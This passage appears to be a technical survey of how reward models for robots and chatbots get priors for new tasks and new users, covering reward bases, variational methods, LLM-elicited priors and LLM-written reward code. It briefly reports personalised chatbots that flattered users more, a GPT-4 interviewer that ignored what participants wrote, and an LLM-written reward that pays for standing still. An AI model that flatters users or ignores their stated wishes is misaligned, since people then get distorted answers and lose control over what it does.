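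A system that collects no feedback on a new task relies entirely on the assumption that people want similar things in it as in the earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer efficient movements and stable handling across many tasks. That is plausible, but an owner who wants the robot to move slowly past a sleeping baby has no way to tell it. The system may give little weight to comparisons that look unfamiliar, but it still doesn't collect the owner's feedback on them.

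Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to beat their method on a task far outside the training family. The hardest case is a person who wants the opposite of what all the earlier tasks had in common. None of these studies tests that case directly, though the slammed door example comes closest.

Adapting a pretrained reward can also go wrong for technical reasons, even if the tasks are closely related. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a reward model pretrained on demonstrations almost stopped changing when training switched to comparisons. Keeping the pretrained reward fixed and learning a correction to add to it worked much better. In *FLoRA* (2025), adapting a reward model to someone's preferred style with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons changed it too much, badly damaging what it had learned about the original task. The paper's remedy was to keep the original weights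 and learn a small adjustment alongside them. How far feedback can correct a prior therefore depends partly on the training method, as well as on how wrong the prior is.

### Choosing the tasks is choosing the values

In SpriteWorld, the demonstrations for every task used the same costs per square: 8 for an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt. Only the goal, the obstacles and the layout varied, so the simulated expert would always accept a path over dirt up to twice as long as one over grass. In the Gaussian formula, a preference that never varies has $\tau^2 = 0$, so $B$ is 1 and no number of observations can change the estimate. A neural network is less rigid, and enough demonstrations could change its reward for grass. But five demonstrations from someone who likes walking on grass would have to outweigh a thousand training tasks in which the expert preferred dirt.

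Some preferences that stay constant across the earlier tasks are worth including in the prior. Xu and colleagues give the examples of avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people, and few owners would want to teach a robot these from scratch. But training treats a preference that nearly everyone shares the same way as one the designer never thought to vary, because both appear as structure common to the tasks.

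Most of these learned priors also come from hand-written rewards. Xu and colleagues computed their SpriteWorld demonstrations from the costs described above. Yu and colleagues trained their experts on programmed rewards, Hejna and Sadigh used a program to generate answers from Meta-World's reward functions, and Liu and Zhang took their Meta-World demonstrations from scripts. Each prior summarizes what programmers decided a task should reward, but it is harder to inspect than Ramachandran and Amir's four formulas because it consists of network weights. Wang and colleagues are an exception, since people answered their comparisons about the earlier tasks.

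Learning from people's own behaviour brings back the problem of telling values from mistakes. The learner usually applies the same choice model to all the earlier tasks. Suppose a robot's owner is tired every evening and drops things on the nearest surface in the kitchen, the study and the hallway. A noisy-rational learner infers in each room that the owner likes things there. Because the mistake is the same in all three rooms, the inferred rewards agree closely, and the robot starts on the living room with a narrow prior in favour of clutter. Learning from ten such rooms instead of three would make the prior even narrower.

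## Using other people's preferences as the prior for a new person

When a robot arrives in a new home, its owner hasn't yet given it any feedback. Researchers call this stage a cold start. The robot's maker may have answers from thousands of other owners, and can use what they wanted as the prior for the new owner. Online shops do much the same when they recommend what customers with similar tastes bought.

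The crudest approach assumes that every new owner has the average owner's reward function. A reward basis is more flexible because it represents each owner's reward function as a weighted mix of shared ones. If earlier owners' tastes in tidying were mostly mixtures of "keep things within reach" and "store like with like", the robot only has to estimate how much weight a new owner puts on each.

### How many numbers a new person has to supply

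LoRe, the method Bose and colleagues developed, does this for chatbot responses. It starts from a pretrained reward model, which turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into an embedding $e(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers. User $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} = 1$$

Each of the $K$ columns of $V$ is one basis function, and $w_u$ holds the user's weights. LoRe first fits $V$ and all the earlier users' weights together, so that the Bradley–Terry model makes those users' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user it keeps $V$ fixed and looks for the weights that best explain that person's few answers:

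$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r))^\top V w}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected.

With eight basis functions, $V$ contains 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, and the earlier users' answers determine all of them. The new user's answers have to determine only seven numbers, since the eight weights add up to one. Fitting a separate reward for this person to the same embeddings would mean determining 4,096 numbers. But five comparisons carry at most five bits, which is less than one bit for each of the seven weights, so many different sets of weights will explain the answers about equally well.

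*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the reward model's own parameters for each user. Each adjustment is the product of a matrix shared by all users and a matrix specific to that user. This method correctly predicted 74.7% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method.

### People who want the opposite

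LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If there is only one basis function, its weight has to be 1, so everyone gets the same reward. Dropping the second rule would let LoRe represent some people as having stronger preferences than others, but not as having opposite ones. If the function gives high scores to long answers, LoRe can't represent a person who likes short ones, however many short answers they choose.

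A second basis function can solve this. If the two functions are $v$ and $-v$, weights of $w$ and $1-w$ give a reward of $(2w-1)v$. Someone with a weight of 0.2 on the first function has a reward of $-0.6v$ and prefers short answers. LoRe therefore needs two functions to represent a single disagreement. A larger basis can still have the same problem, because if all eight functions give long answers more reward to some degree, every mixture of them does too.

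*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weights for named values such as benevolence and achievement. Positive weights are easier to defend there, because people who care little about achievement don't usually want failure. The method sorts people into groups and gives each person their group's weights. It also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them.

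### Variational alternatives

Fitting weights to a few answers produces one best guess, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), infers a probability distribution instead. One network, the encoder, reads a user's comparisons $D_u$ and returns a Gaussian distribution $q$ over a list of numbers $z$ that describes the user. Another network computes the reward from the prompt, the response and $z$. Training maximises

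$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the model predicts the user's choices well. The second penalizes descriptions of the user that depart from the prior, which is the same standard Gaussian for everyone.

The penalty discourages specific descriptions of users, so if the reward network can predict most choices from the text alone, training may drive the descriptions back to the prior. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens to VPL. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in each user's comparisons and gave the result to the encoder, as if it came from a person with the opposite preferences. In a working version, the average of $z$ changed sign, but in a collapsed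 version the encoder produced the same description for both people, so the system would have given a dog lover and a dog hater the same reward. To prevent this, they train the encoder so that swapping the responses reverses the description.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, VRF, represents each user as a Gaussian and gives more weight to basis functions whose Gaussians lie close to the user's. It also replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a mixture learned from the population, so the estimate for a user with few answers stays near patterns that earlier users shared.

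### Separating the population from the person

A personalised model can predict someone's choices well without having learned anything about that person, if most people would have made the same choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested for this by splitting the weights in two:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

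The population term $\bar w$ is the same for everyone, and the personal term $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s difference from it. Both can be negative. Training penalises large personal terms, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the population's reward. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives everyone the same reward function, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

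Eldagla and colleagues used two datasets that record who gave each answer, PRISM and Community Alignment. For PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in 2023, using their own prompts, and rated up to four responses at a time. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. The study used 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 English-language users from Community Alignment. The median user in the Community Alignment sample had 225 comparisons, roughly ten times as many as in PRISM.

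On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the new method predicted 3.0 percentage points more. All of this gain came from the population term; removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal terms still contributed nothing when fitted without a penalty, or when the analysis included only the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

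The researchers also tested the cold-start case by fitting the basis and the population term on 140 Community Alignment users, then learning only a personal term for each of 60 new users.

| Answers from the new person | Pretrained model | Population term only | With personal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

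The loss of 1.2 points at five answers is about as large as its margin of error, so adapting may not have done any harm. But it clearly didn't help, since the system would have done at least as well if it had ignored the answers. Someone who compared the adapted model only with the pretrained one would see accuracy rise from 63.8% to 65.4%, and could easily conclude that five answers were enough to learn a person's taste.

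A population term is also specific to the population it was fitted to. The term fitted to PRISM predicted PRISM choices better than the pretrained model did (63.3% to 59.0%), but it predicted Community Alignment choices worse (59.8% to 63.6%). This is negative transfer between groups of people, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and in how answers were collected.

### What the method can find when it is there

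A method that finds no personal preferences may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with built-in preferences. Each user liked some qualities in a response and disliked others, such as confidence or formatting, and all of them judged the same 1,200 responses. For 37% of the pairs of responses, at least two users disagreed about which was better. In one run, a single reward for all users predicted 52% of the choices, while rewards fitted to each user predicted 91%.

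The results for these users also show the benefit of negative weights. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of the choices, about the same as guessing, while the new method predicted 89.0%. LoRe reached 88.8% with a second function, as the calculation with $v$ and $-v$ suggests. Identifying people was harder than predicting their choices, and the new method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted taste instead of someone else's.

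In another test, the researchers planted a preference in the real PRISM embeddings. They divided the users into two groups, one that liked a certain quality and one that disliked it, and gave each user 15 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. So 15 comparisons can be enough, at least when a strong preference divides users into two opposed groups.

The planted preference was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two reported strengths, it shifted each pair of responses along one direction by half the typical distance between two responses. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a typical shift along any one direction would be about 1/64 of that distance, or 1/32 of the planted shift. This comparison is rough because embeddings aren't that even. Still, the test provides little evidence about whether the method would detect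 an ordinary, mild preference.

### Why LoRe's published results look so much better

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, against 62.5% for a single shared reward. Accuracy was just as high for new users, who had supplied fewer than four examples on average. That would be strong evidence that a few answers are enough to predict a new user's choices.

Eldagla and colleagues attribute the high published accuracies to a bug in the data preparation code. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When both responses were formatted the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model. In their Community Alignment runs with the corrected code, LoRe predicted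 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training data.

They say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, who developed LoRe, supports this explanation. Bose and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply or a correction. It also isn't clear why a bug that produces 98% accuracy would have led to a published figure of 71%. But separate evidence supports the lower number. When Lee and colleagues ran LoRe on PRISM with a different language model, it scored 60.0%, and a single shared reward scored 60.1%.

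### Are there personal preferences to learn?

People clearly differ in what they want from a chatbot, so the lack of a gain needs explaining. There may have been too little data per person. This fits PRISM better than Community Alignment, where even the heaviest users gained nothing, though there were only 37 of them. Or most personal preferences may be weak compared with the randomness in people's answers. More comparisons would then help eventually, but it could take far more than anyone is willing to give.

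The preferences may also exist in a form that the method can't use. Its embeddings came from a reward model trained to give one score for everybody, and that training gave little incentive to keep information about how people's preferences differ. A fixed set of weights also can't represent a taste that changes with the situation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

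Alternatively, the population term may already contain some of the personal differences. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. A shared model can then learn what people who ask a certain kind of question usually like, without knowing who is asking. Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results concern what their method can recover and don't show that individual preferences are absent.

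### Studies that do find personal gains

Several studies report gains from personalisation, but many of them tested it on artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the widely used benchmark PersonalLLM builds each user from a combination of existing reward models. Its users therefore have a reward basis by construction. On the most varied of these users, Lee and colleagues found that VRF predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a shared reward. For the real people in PRISM, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. When they replaced the learned prior over users with a standard Gaussian, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 60.2%, so the small gain depended on what the system had learned from other people. Removing some other parts of the method reduced accuracy even more.

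Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat larger gain with a language model that writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it judges the responses. It predicted 65.3% of choices in a filtered version of PRISM, compared with 63.3% for a shared reward. Averaging over many such judgments, including some based on similar users, raised accuracy to 68.1%. VPL reached 58.3%. The filter selected people whose preferences looked easy to personalise, so these figures probably overstate the gain for a typical person. The new model also reasons before it answers and the shared reward doesn't, which could account for some of the difference.

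A comparison within the same model is more telling. Its accuracy was 57.7% when it judged responses using only the histories of eight similar users, and 65.3% when it used the person's own history. Eldagla and colleagues looked for this kind of gap and didn't find one. Some of the gap here may come from context, since a person's history can include earlier turns of the same conversation.

Preferences that people state in words may be easier to use than those inferred from their choices. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of user-specific preferences, an idealised judge was almost always right, while three reward models from one family scored between 49% and 75% depending on the topic. The largest did worse than the mid-sized one, so a bigger model isn't necessarily better at this.

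The best test is to ask the people themselves. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The chatbots were an ordinary model, a model given information about the participant in its instructions, a model trained on everybody's pooled PRISM answers, and a model trained on the same answers with a personal profile for each participant. Each profile was a weighted mix of shared components, much like a reward basis.

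On a 100-point scale, participants rated the personal version 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. The difference of about 1.5 points between the personal and pooled versions was statistically significant. When participants instead ranked the chatbots after the conversations, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they came first. Personal tuning seemed to help these people, but about three quarters of the improvement came from learning what people in general had liked.

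Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and judge the same conversations. It picked the real person's favourite of the four chatbots 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. The simulated users put the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall, so they are useful for comparing systems, but they are a poor substitute for learning what a particular person likes.

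Pooled preferences can include traits that few people would ask for. The two tuned chatbots flattered and agreed with people more than the others did, and behaved more like a friend than a tool. Participants rated conversations with these traits higher, although Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. The personal system uses a generic profile learned from all earlier participants for each new user, who would therefore get a more flattering chatbot before giving any answers.

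## Asking a language model to state the prior

A reward basis has to come from earlier users' answers, and a new product or service has no earlier users. A designer could instead ask a large language model, which has learned about what people want and what they pay for it from a huge amount of text. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) have a language model estimate a new user's preferences before the user makes any choices. They turn the estimates into a prior, which a Bayesian learner updates as the real choices come in.

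### From francs per hour to a coefficient

One of the datasets is a survey of intercity travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller made nine choices between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic railway, with varying prices and travel times.

The learner treats a traveller's reward as a weighted sum of travel time, cost and a liking for each kind of transport. Asking a language model for the weights directly is awkward because they have no natural units. Nobody can say whether a person's weight on time is −0.6 or −6 without knowing the scale. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask for amounts of money:

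1. The prompt describes the choice and the traveller, for example a woman aged 39–54 with a middling income who commutes second class and pays her own fare. The language model replies with three numbers: how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for the train or the car over Swissmetro if time and cost were the same.
2. A formula converts each amount into a coefficient, which is a weight on the learner's scale.
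3. The learner puts a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 around each coefficient. These Gaussians are the prior.
4. After each real choice, the learner applies Bayes' rule. Its choice model is the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

For travel time, the formula comes to

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = -\frac{V}{60}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{time}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

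where $V$ is the stated value of an hour in francs, and $s_{\text{time}}$ and $s_{\text{cost}}$ are the standard deviations of the travel times (in minutes) and costs in the survey. The coefficient for cost is always −1.

Suppose the language model answers 30 francs an hour, and the standard deviations are 60 minutes and 50 francs (all invented numbers). A minute is then worth half a franc, and the coefficient on time is −0.5 × 60/50 = −0.6. If Swissmetro is an hour faster than the train and costs 20 francs more, the traveller saves time worth 30 francs, for a net gain of 10 francs, or 10/50 = 0.2 on the reward scale. If she has no other reason to prefer either, these coefficients give her a 55% chance of choosing Swissmetro.

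Now suppose she takes the train. If the coefficients for time and cost are the only unknowns, the time coefficient moves from −0.6 to about −0.16 and the cost coefficient from −1 to about −1.17. The new values imply that she would pay about 7 francs to save an hour, instead of 30.

One choice can change the estimate this much because the prior is very wide. It gives a 27% chance that the traveller prefers longer journeys and a 16% chance that she prefers higher prices. The researchers, not the language model, chose this width using 100 other travellers from the Swiss survey, then kept it for all the other datasets. They also fixed the coefficient for cost, which, much like the rationality parameter $\alpha$, determines how consistently people are expected to respond to price.

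### What the stated prior is worth

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each of seven datasets, using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a person's choices before the learner had seen any of them. "Survey" is a prior fitted to the choices and profiles of all the other people in the dataset (284 to 1,204 people, depending on the dataset).

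| Choice | No information | Task only | Task and profile | Survey | Worth in surveyed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 |
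| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 |

The last column is the number of people a company would have to survey to get a prior with the same log-loss. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the option the person chose. Lower log-loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most.

With a profile, the stated prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The biggest gains are partly due to a poor baseline. On the Swiss and London data, the uninformed prior did worse than guessing, which would have been right 35% and 25% of the time, respectively. Measured against guessing, the gain is about 27 points instead of 37 on the Swiss data, and about 37 instead of 40 on the London data.

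The uninformed prior also treats people as equally likely to enjoy or dislike high prices. The new method sets the coefficient for cost to −1 before the language model answers, and the Swiss prompt includes the information that time and cost reduce reward. A designer could specify without a language model that people dislike paying and waiting. None of the comparison methods uses that assumption by itself, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the language model's answers.

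The advantage in accuracy was also short-lived for the London trips, the electric cars and the beer, where the uninformed learner caught up after a single choice, although its log-loss was still worse. For the Swiss travellers, the US car buyers and the credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points lasted to the end of the test. Measured by accuracy, the stated prior was as useful as survey data from at most about six users on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65 users and very uncertain. The stated prior could therefore help a new service with its first few customers. Once 25 people have answered a survey, their average preferences are at least as good a starting point as the language model's estimates, measured by log-loss, on all seven datasets.

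The prior did worst on the Chinese car buyers. With profiles, its log-loss was 1.150, compared with 1.100 for no information, though the difference was far from statistically significant. Without profiles, it was 1.077. The prior with profiles did better on the US buyers, who answered the same survey, with a log-loss of 0.989 compared with 1.101 for no information. The language model may have learned less about Chinese buyers, but their choices were also harder to predict from survey data. The figure of six surveyed users for China is misleading because the prior only beats surveys so small that the fitted learner is badly overconfident.

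A prior from a different language model can make predictions worse than having no information. Gemma-3-12B gave implausibly large amounts of money, which raised the log-loss on the Swiss data to about 1.95, compared with 1.09 for no information. Six other models were within about two points of Qwen's accuracy on the same data. Researchers have also found that bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error, can do worse than starting from scratch when they start from a language model's simulated preferences and those preferences are wrong.

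### Knowledge of the task, not of the person

Most of the prior's value comes from the language model's knowledge of the task. For the "task only" column, the prompt replaced the personal profile with a phrase such as "a Swiss intercity traveller", so everyone got the same prior. Adding the profile improved accuracy by 15 points for the London trips, 8 for beer and 7 for the Swiss travellers. On the other four datasets, accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher without the profile, although only the credit card difference was statistically significant. Leaving out the profile reduced the number of surveyed users the prior was worth from 38 to 22 for beer and from 10 to 6 for Swiss travel, but hardly changed it for the other datasets.

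The London profiles include whether someone has a driving licence and whether the household has a car. These facts affect which trips a person can make, so part of the largest gain may have little to do with what people value. The priors fitted to surveys also gained little from profiles, except for the London trips and beer. Age, gender and income apparently don't help much in predicting most of these choices, whether the prior comes from a language model or from surveys. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that a shared reward predicted people's choices between chatbot responses as well as a personal one did.

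A designer who leaves out the profile therefore loses little on most of these datasets and avoids guesses about a person based on stereotypes about their age or gender.

### Stated ranges are too narrow

A language model can also give a plausible range for each amount, so its answers could set the width of the prior as well as the centre. Arcanjo and colleagues tried this on the Swiss data.

| Width of the prior | Accuracy before any choices | Log-loss before any choices | Log-loss after six choices |
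|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 66.5% | 0.883 | 0.842 |
| 16 times as wide | 54.7% | 0.975 | 0.618 |
| Fixed at 1 | 62.5% | 0.853 | 0.624 |

With the stated ranges, the learner hardly learned from the travellers' choices. The ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before it learned as fast as it did with the fixed width. If the language model in the invented example had given a range of 20 to 40 francs an hour (two standard deviations either side of 30), choosing the train would have lowered the estimate by about 0.3 francs instead of 23.

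The stated ranges had the highest accuracy of the three priors before any choices were observed, so a designer who looked only at that figure would have picked the prior that led to the worst learning. Using the spread of eight separate replies caused a similar problem, because replies to the same question vary much less than travellers do.

Other studies have found the same overconfidence. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics, such as how common a disease is, with 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have to be between 3 and 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but making a model reason for longer didn't consistently help.

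One cause may be that models fall back on a familiar number. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) found that GPT-4o tended to give a standard deviation of 0.1 when estimating correlations, even if the prompt contained no context.

The overconfidence varies by subject, so no single correction will fix it. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), three language models gave 95% intervals for the coefficients of statistical models. The intervals contained 90% to 100% of the reference values for a diabetes dataset but only 10% to 40% for a breast cancer dataset. *OpenEstimate* (2025) is more encouraging. For the best models, 80% of the true values lay within 1 to 2.5 standard deviations of the estimate, compared with about 1.3 for a well-calibrated Gaussian. The priors were often inaccurate by themselves, but they did at least as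 well as naive priors when combined with data.

The Swiss ranges may also describe the average commuter, whereas the learner needs a prior for one person. A language model could be right that commuters like this one value an hour at 20 to 40 francs on average, while individual commuters range from 5 to 100. The prior has to be wide enough to cover those individual differences.

### Features, weights and written descriptions

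Three other methods use a language model to build a prior, and they get different things from the model. They are *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), OPEN, from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), and *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What the language model supplies | What serves as the prior |
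|---|---|---|
| AutoElicit | A mean and a standard deviation for each weight, in reply to 100 differently worded prompts | A mixture of the 100 Gaussians |
| OPEN | Ten features, ranked by importance | Gaussians centred on zero, wider for higher-ranked features |
| BED-LLM | A varied list of possible answers or user descriptions | Equal probability for each item on the list |

Capstick and colleagues designed AutoElicit for medical prediction. On a private dataset about urinary infections in people with dementia, a model using its prior reached the same peak accuracy as one using an uninformed prior, but did so 220 days earlier in the study, with about 15 labelled cases. The language model can't have memorised this dataset because it is private, whereas the seven datasets in *Agentic-Priors* are all public.

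AutoElicit did less well when Arcanjo and colleagues adapted it to those seven datasets. It predicted more choices correctly than the uninformed prior on five of them, but had a worse log-loss on six. These results are consistent with overconfidence, possibly because AutoElicit takes its standard deviations from the language model. It also asks for weights without units, which makes their size hard to judge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Arcanjo and colleagues had to write a new prompt for a kind of task that AutoElicit wasn't designed for.

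Capstick and colleagues warn that a prior stated by a language model may contain unwanted bias. They suggest using an uninformative prior for any feature that could introduce this bias, directly or indirectly, which works only if someone can identify those features.

OPEN gives GPT-4 a description of the task, such as recommending news articles, and asks it only to list features and estimate how much each one matters. One feature might be whether an article discusses science. GPT-4 doesn't estimate whether the reader likes a feature, so the sign of its weight has to come from the reader's answers. The prior multiplies the spread of the weight for the feature ranked $i$ by $1.2 - 0.12i$. If the ranks run from 1 to 10, the last feature's weight has a spread of zero, and no answer could ever change it. If they run from 0 to 9, the last feature's weight has a tenth of the first's spread.

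The method then calculates which comparison would be most informative, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with two sample articles. In a study with about 40 people per version, OPEN's predictions of which *New York Times* articles people would choose improved faster than those of versions in which GPT-4 chose the questions or made the predictions. The score counts only improvement from the first answer onwards, so it doesn't measure how good the prior was before then. People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly, which is a reason to be careful with a language model's ranking too.

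To recommend films, BED-LLM has a language model write varied paragraphs, each describing a possible user's taste. After every answer, it removes the descriptions that don't fit, adds new ones and gives all of them equal probability. It chooses questions by the same measure of information as Bıyık and colleagues, so it avoids questions whose answers would reveal little about the user's taste in films.

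Here too, giving the descriptions equal probabilities favors the tastes that appear in more of them. If seven of ten descriptions are of thriller fans, the learner starts with a 70% probability that the user likes thrillers. A taste that appears in none of them gets zero probability, although it could appear in a later batch. In tests with 200 simulated users and five questions each, BED-LLM's recommendations got somewhat higher ratings than those of a language model that simply asked its own questions. Language models played the users and gave the ratings, so the result may not hold for real film fans.

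### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the whole reward function as a program. *Residual Reward Models* tests this as one source of the fixed reward that human comparisons then correct. GPT-5 wrote five candidate rewards from a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code. The researchers kept the one that ran best and never revised it.

For robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, these rewards were the best of the three kinds of prior tested. For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote

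$$r = 1.0\,v + 0.5\,u + 0.5\,h$$

where $v$ is highest at a speed of 1 metre per second, $u$ is highest when the torso is upright and $h$ is highest at normal standing height. These are sensible things to reward, but adding them up lets the walker earn points for standing well without going anywhere. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a term that grows with speed. The table shows what a perfectly upright walker earns at each speed, as a share of the maximum.

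| Speed (metres per second) | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 100% |

Walking at the right speed earns the most under GPT-5's reward. But a walker that is just starting to move gains almost nothing from its first steps and loses points if they make it wobble, so early in training the reward favours standing still, which the human comparisons first have to overcome. Learning was slower than with a hand-written prior that only penalised leaning over, but better than learning without a prior. GPT-5's reward also penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the benchmark doesn't count as a mistake.

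Anyone who can read the code can find both problems in a few minutes, which isn't possible with assumptions stored in a reward model's weights. But the researchers could tell that they were problems only because the benchmark has a correct reward to compare with, which a household robot's owner doesn't have.

### Keeping an explicit prior or learning in context

A simpler approach, called in-context learning, is to put the user's profile and past choices into the prompt and ask the language model to predict the next choice. This needs no coefficients, Gaussians or choice model. The prior is implicit in the language model, which also does the updating internally.

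Asking a language model to predict choices directly has so far mostly worked less well than asking it to state a prior. In tests by Arcanjo and colleagues, before any choices were observed, Qwen's direct predictions were up to 18 points less accurate than the stated prior and never significantly more accurate. As choices came in, the direct predictions fell further behind on four of the seven datasets.

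A language model may be able to state a prior that it doesn't use when making predictions. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make predictions for random inputs, then worked out which weights would produce them. The implied weights were often close to zero, even though the same model gave informative priors when asked for them. They could compare the model's updating with Bayes' rule on only two datasets, and the model came close to the rule on one.

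Language models also tend to make guesses that earlier answers have ruled out. Choudhury and colleagues tested this with 20 Questions, where a player identifies something by asking yes/no questions. With GPT-4o and a set of animals, BED-LLM succeeded 93% of the time, but only 25% when it used GPT-4o's guesses without removing those that contradicted earlier answers. The unfiltered guesses also vary too little. In one test, the researchers asked 200 times for a random famous person who fitted the answers so far, and most of the replies were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh.

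In the news study, OPEN made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same questions and answers. One participant who used a version in which GPT-4 asked open-ended questions complained that it ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 relied too much on its prior.

The models in these comparisons are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may update more reliably. In-context learning would still make the prior harder to correct. Arcanjo and colleagues could widen the Swiss ranges sixteenfold because the ranges were separate numbers. A designer who finds that an in-context learner gives too little weight to its user's feedback can reword the prompt or retrain the model, but has no separate number to change.

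## Values that reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model for chatbot responses usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it has a prior even if nobody asks the language model to state one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the usual conversion. A language model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a hidden representation $h(x,y)$, the kind of embedding that LoRe uses, and predicts the next word from it. Developers replace the part that predicts words with a list of weights $u$, so that the network returns a single score:

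$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

They then train $u$ and the rest of the network on people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.

The weights in $u$ usually start out random, so the initial scores are meaningless. The prior comes from $h$, because responses with similar representations get similar scores, and a comparison that raises the score of one tends to raise the others too. Suppose people prefer a reply that comforts a grieving user to one that lists practical steps. The reward model will extend this preference to replies that nobody has compared, and pretraining largely determines which ones. Training in small steps also keeps the network fairly close to where it started, as it did with MandRIL.

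How the score is computed also matters. Razin and colleagues compared the usual design with one that scores a response by how much training has raised the language model's probability of producing it. Both designs used the same language models, comparisons and training objective. In the second design, raising a response's score may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it, because training acts more directly on particular words. The usual design was generally better at ranking paraphrased and translated responses, while the second design did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

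### The base model as a prior over responses

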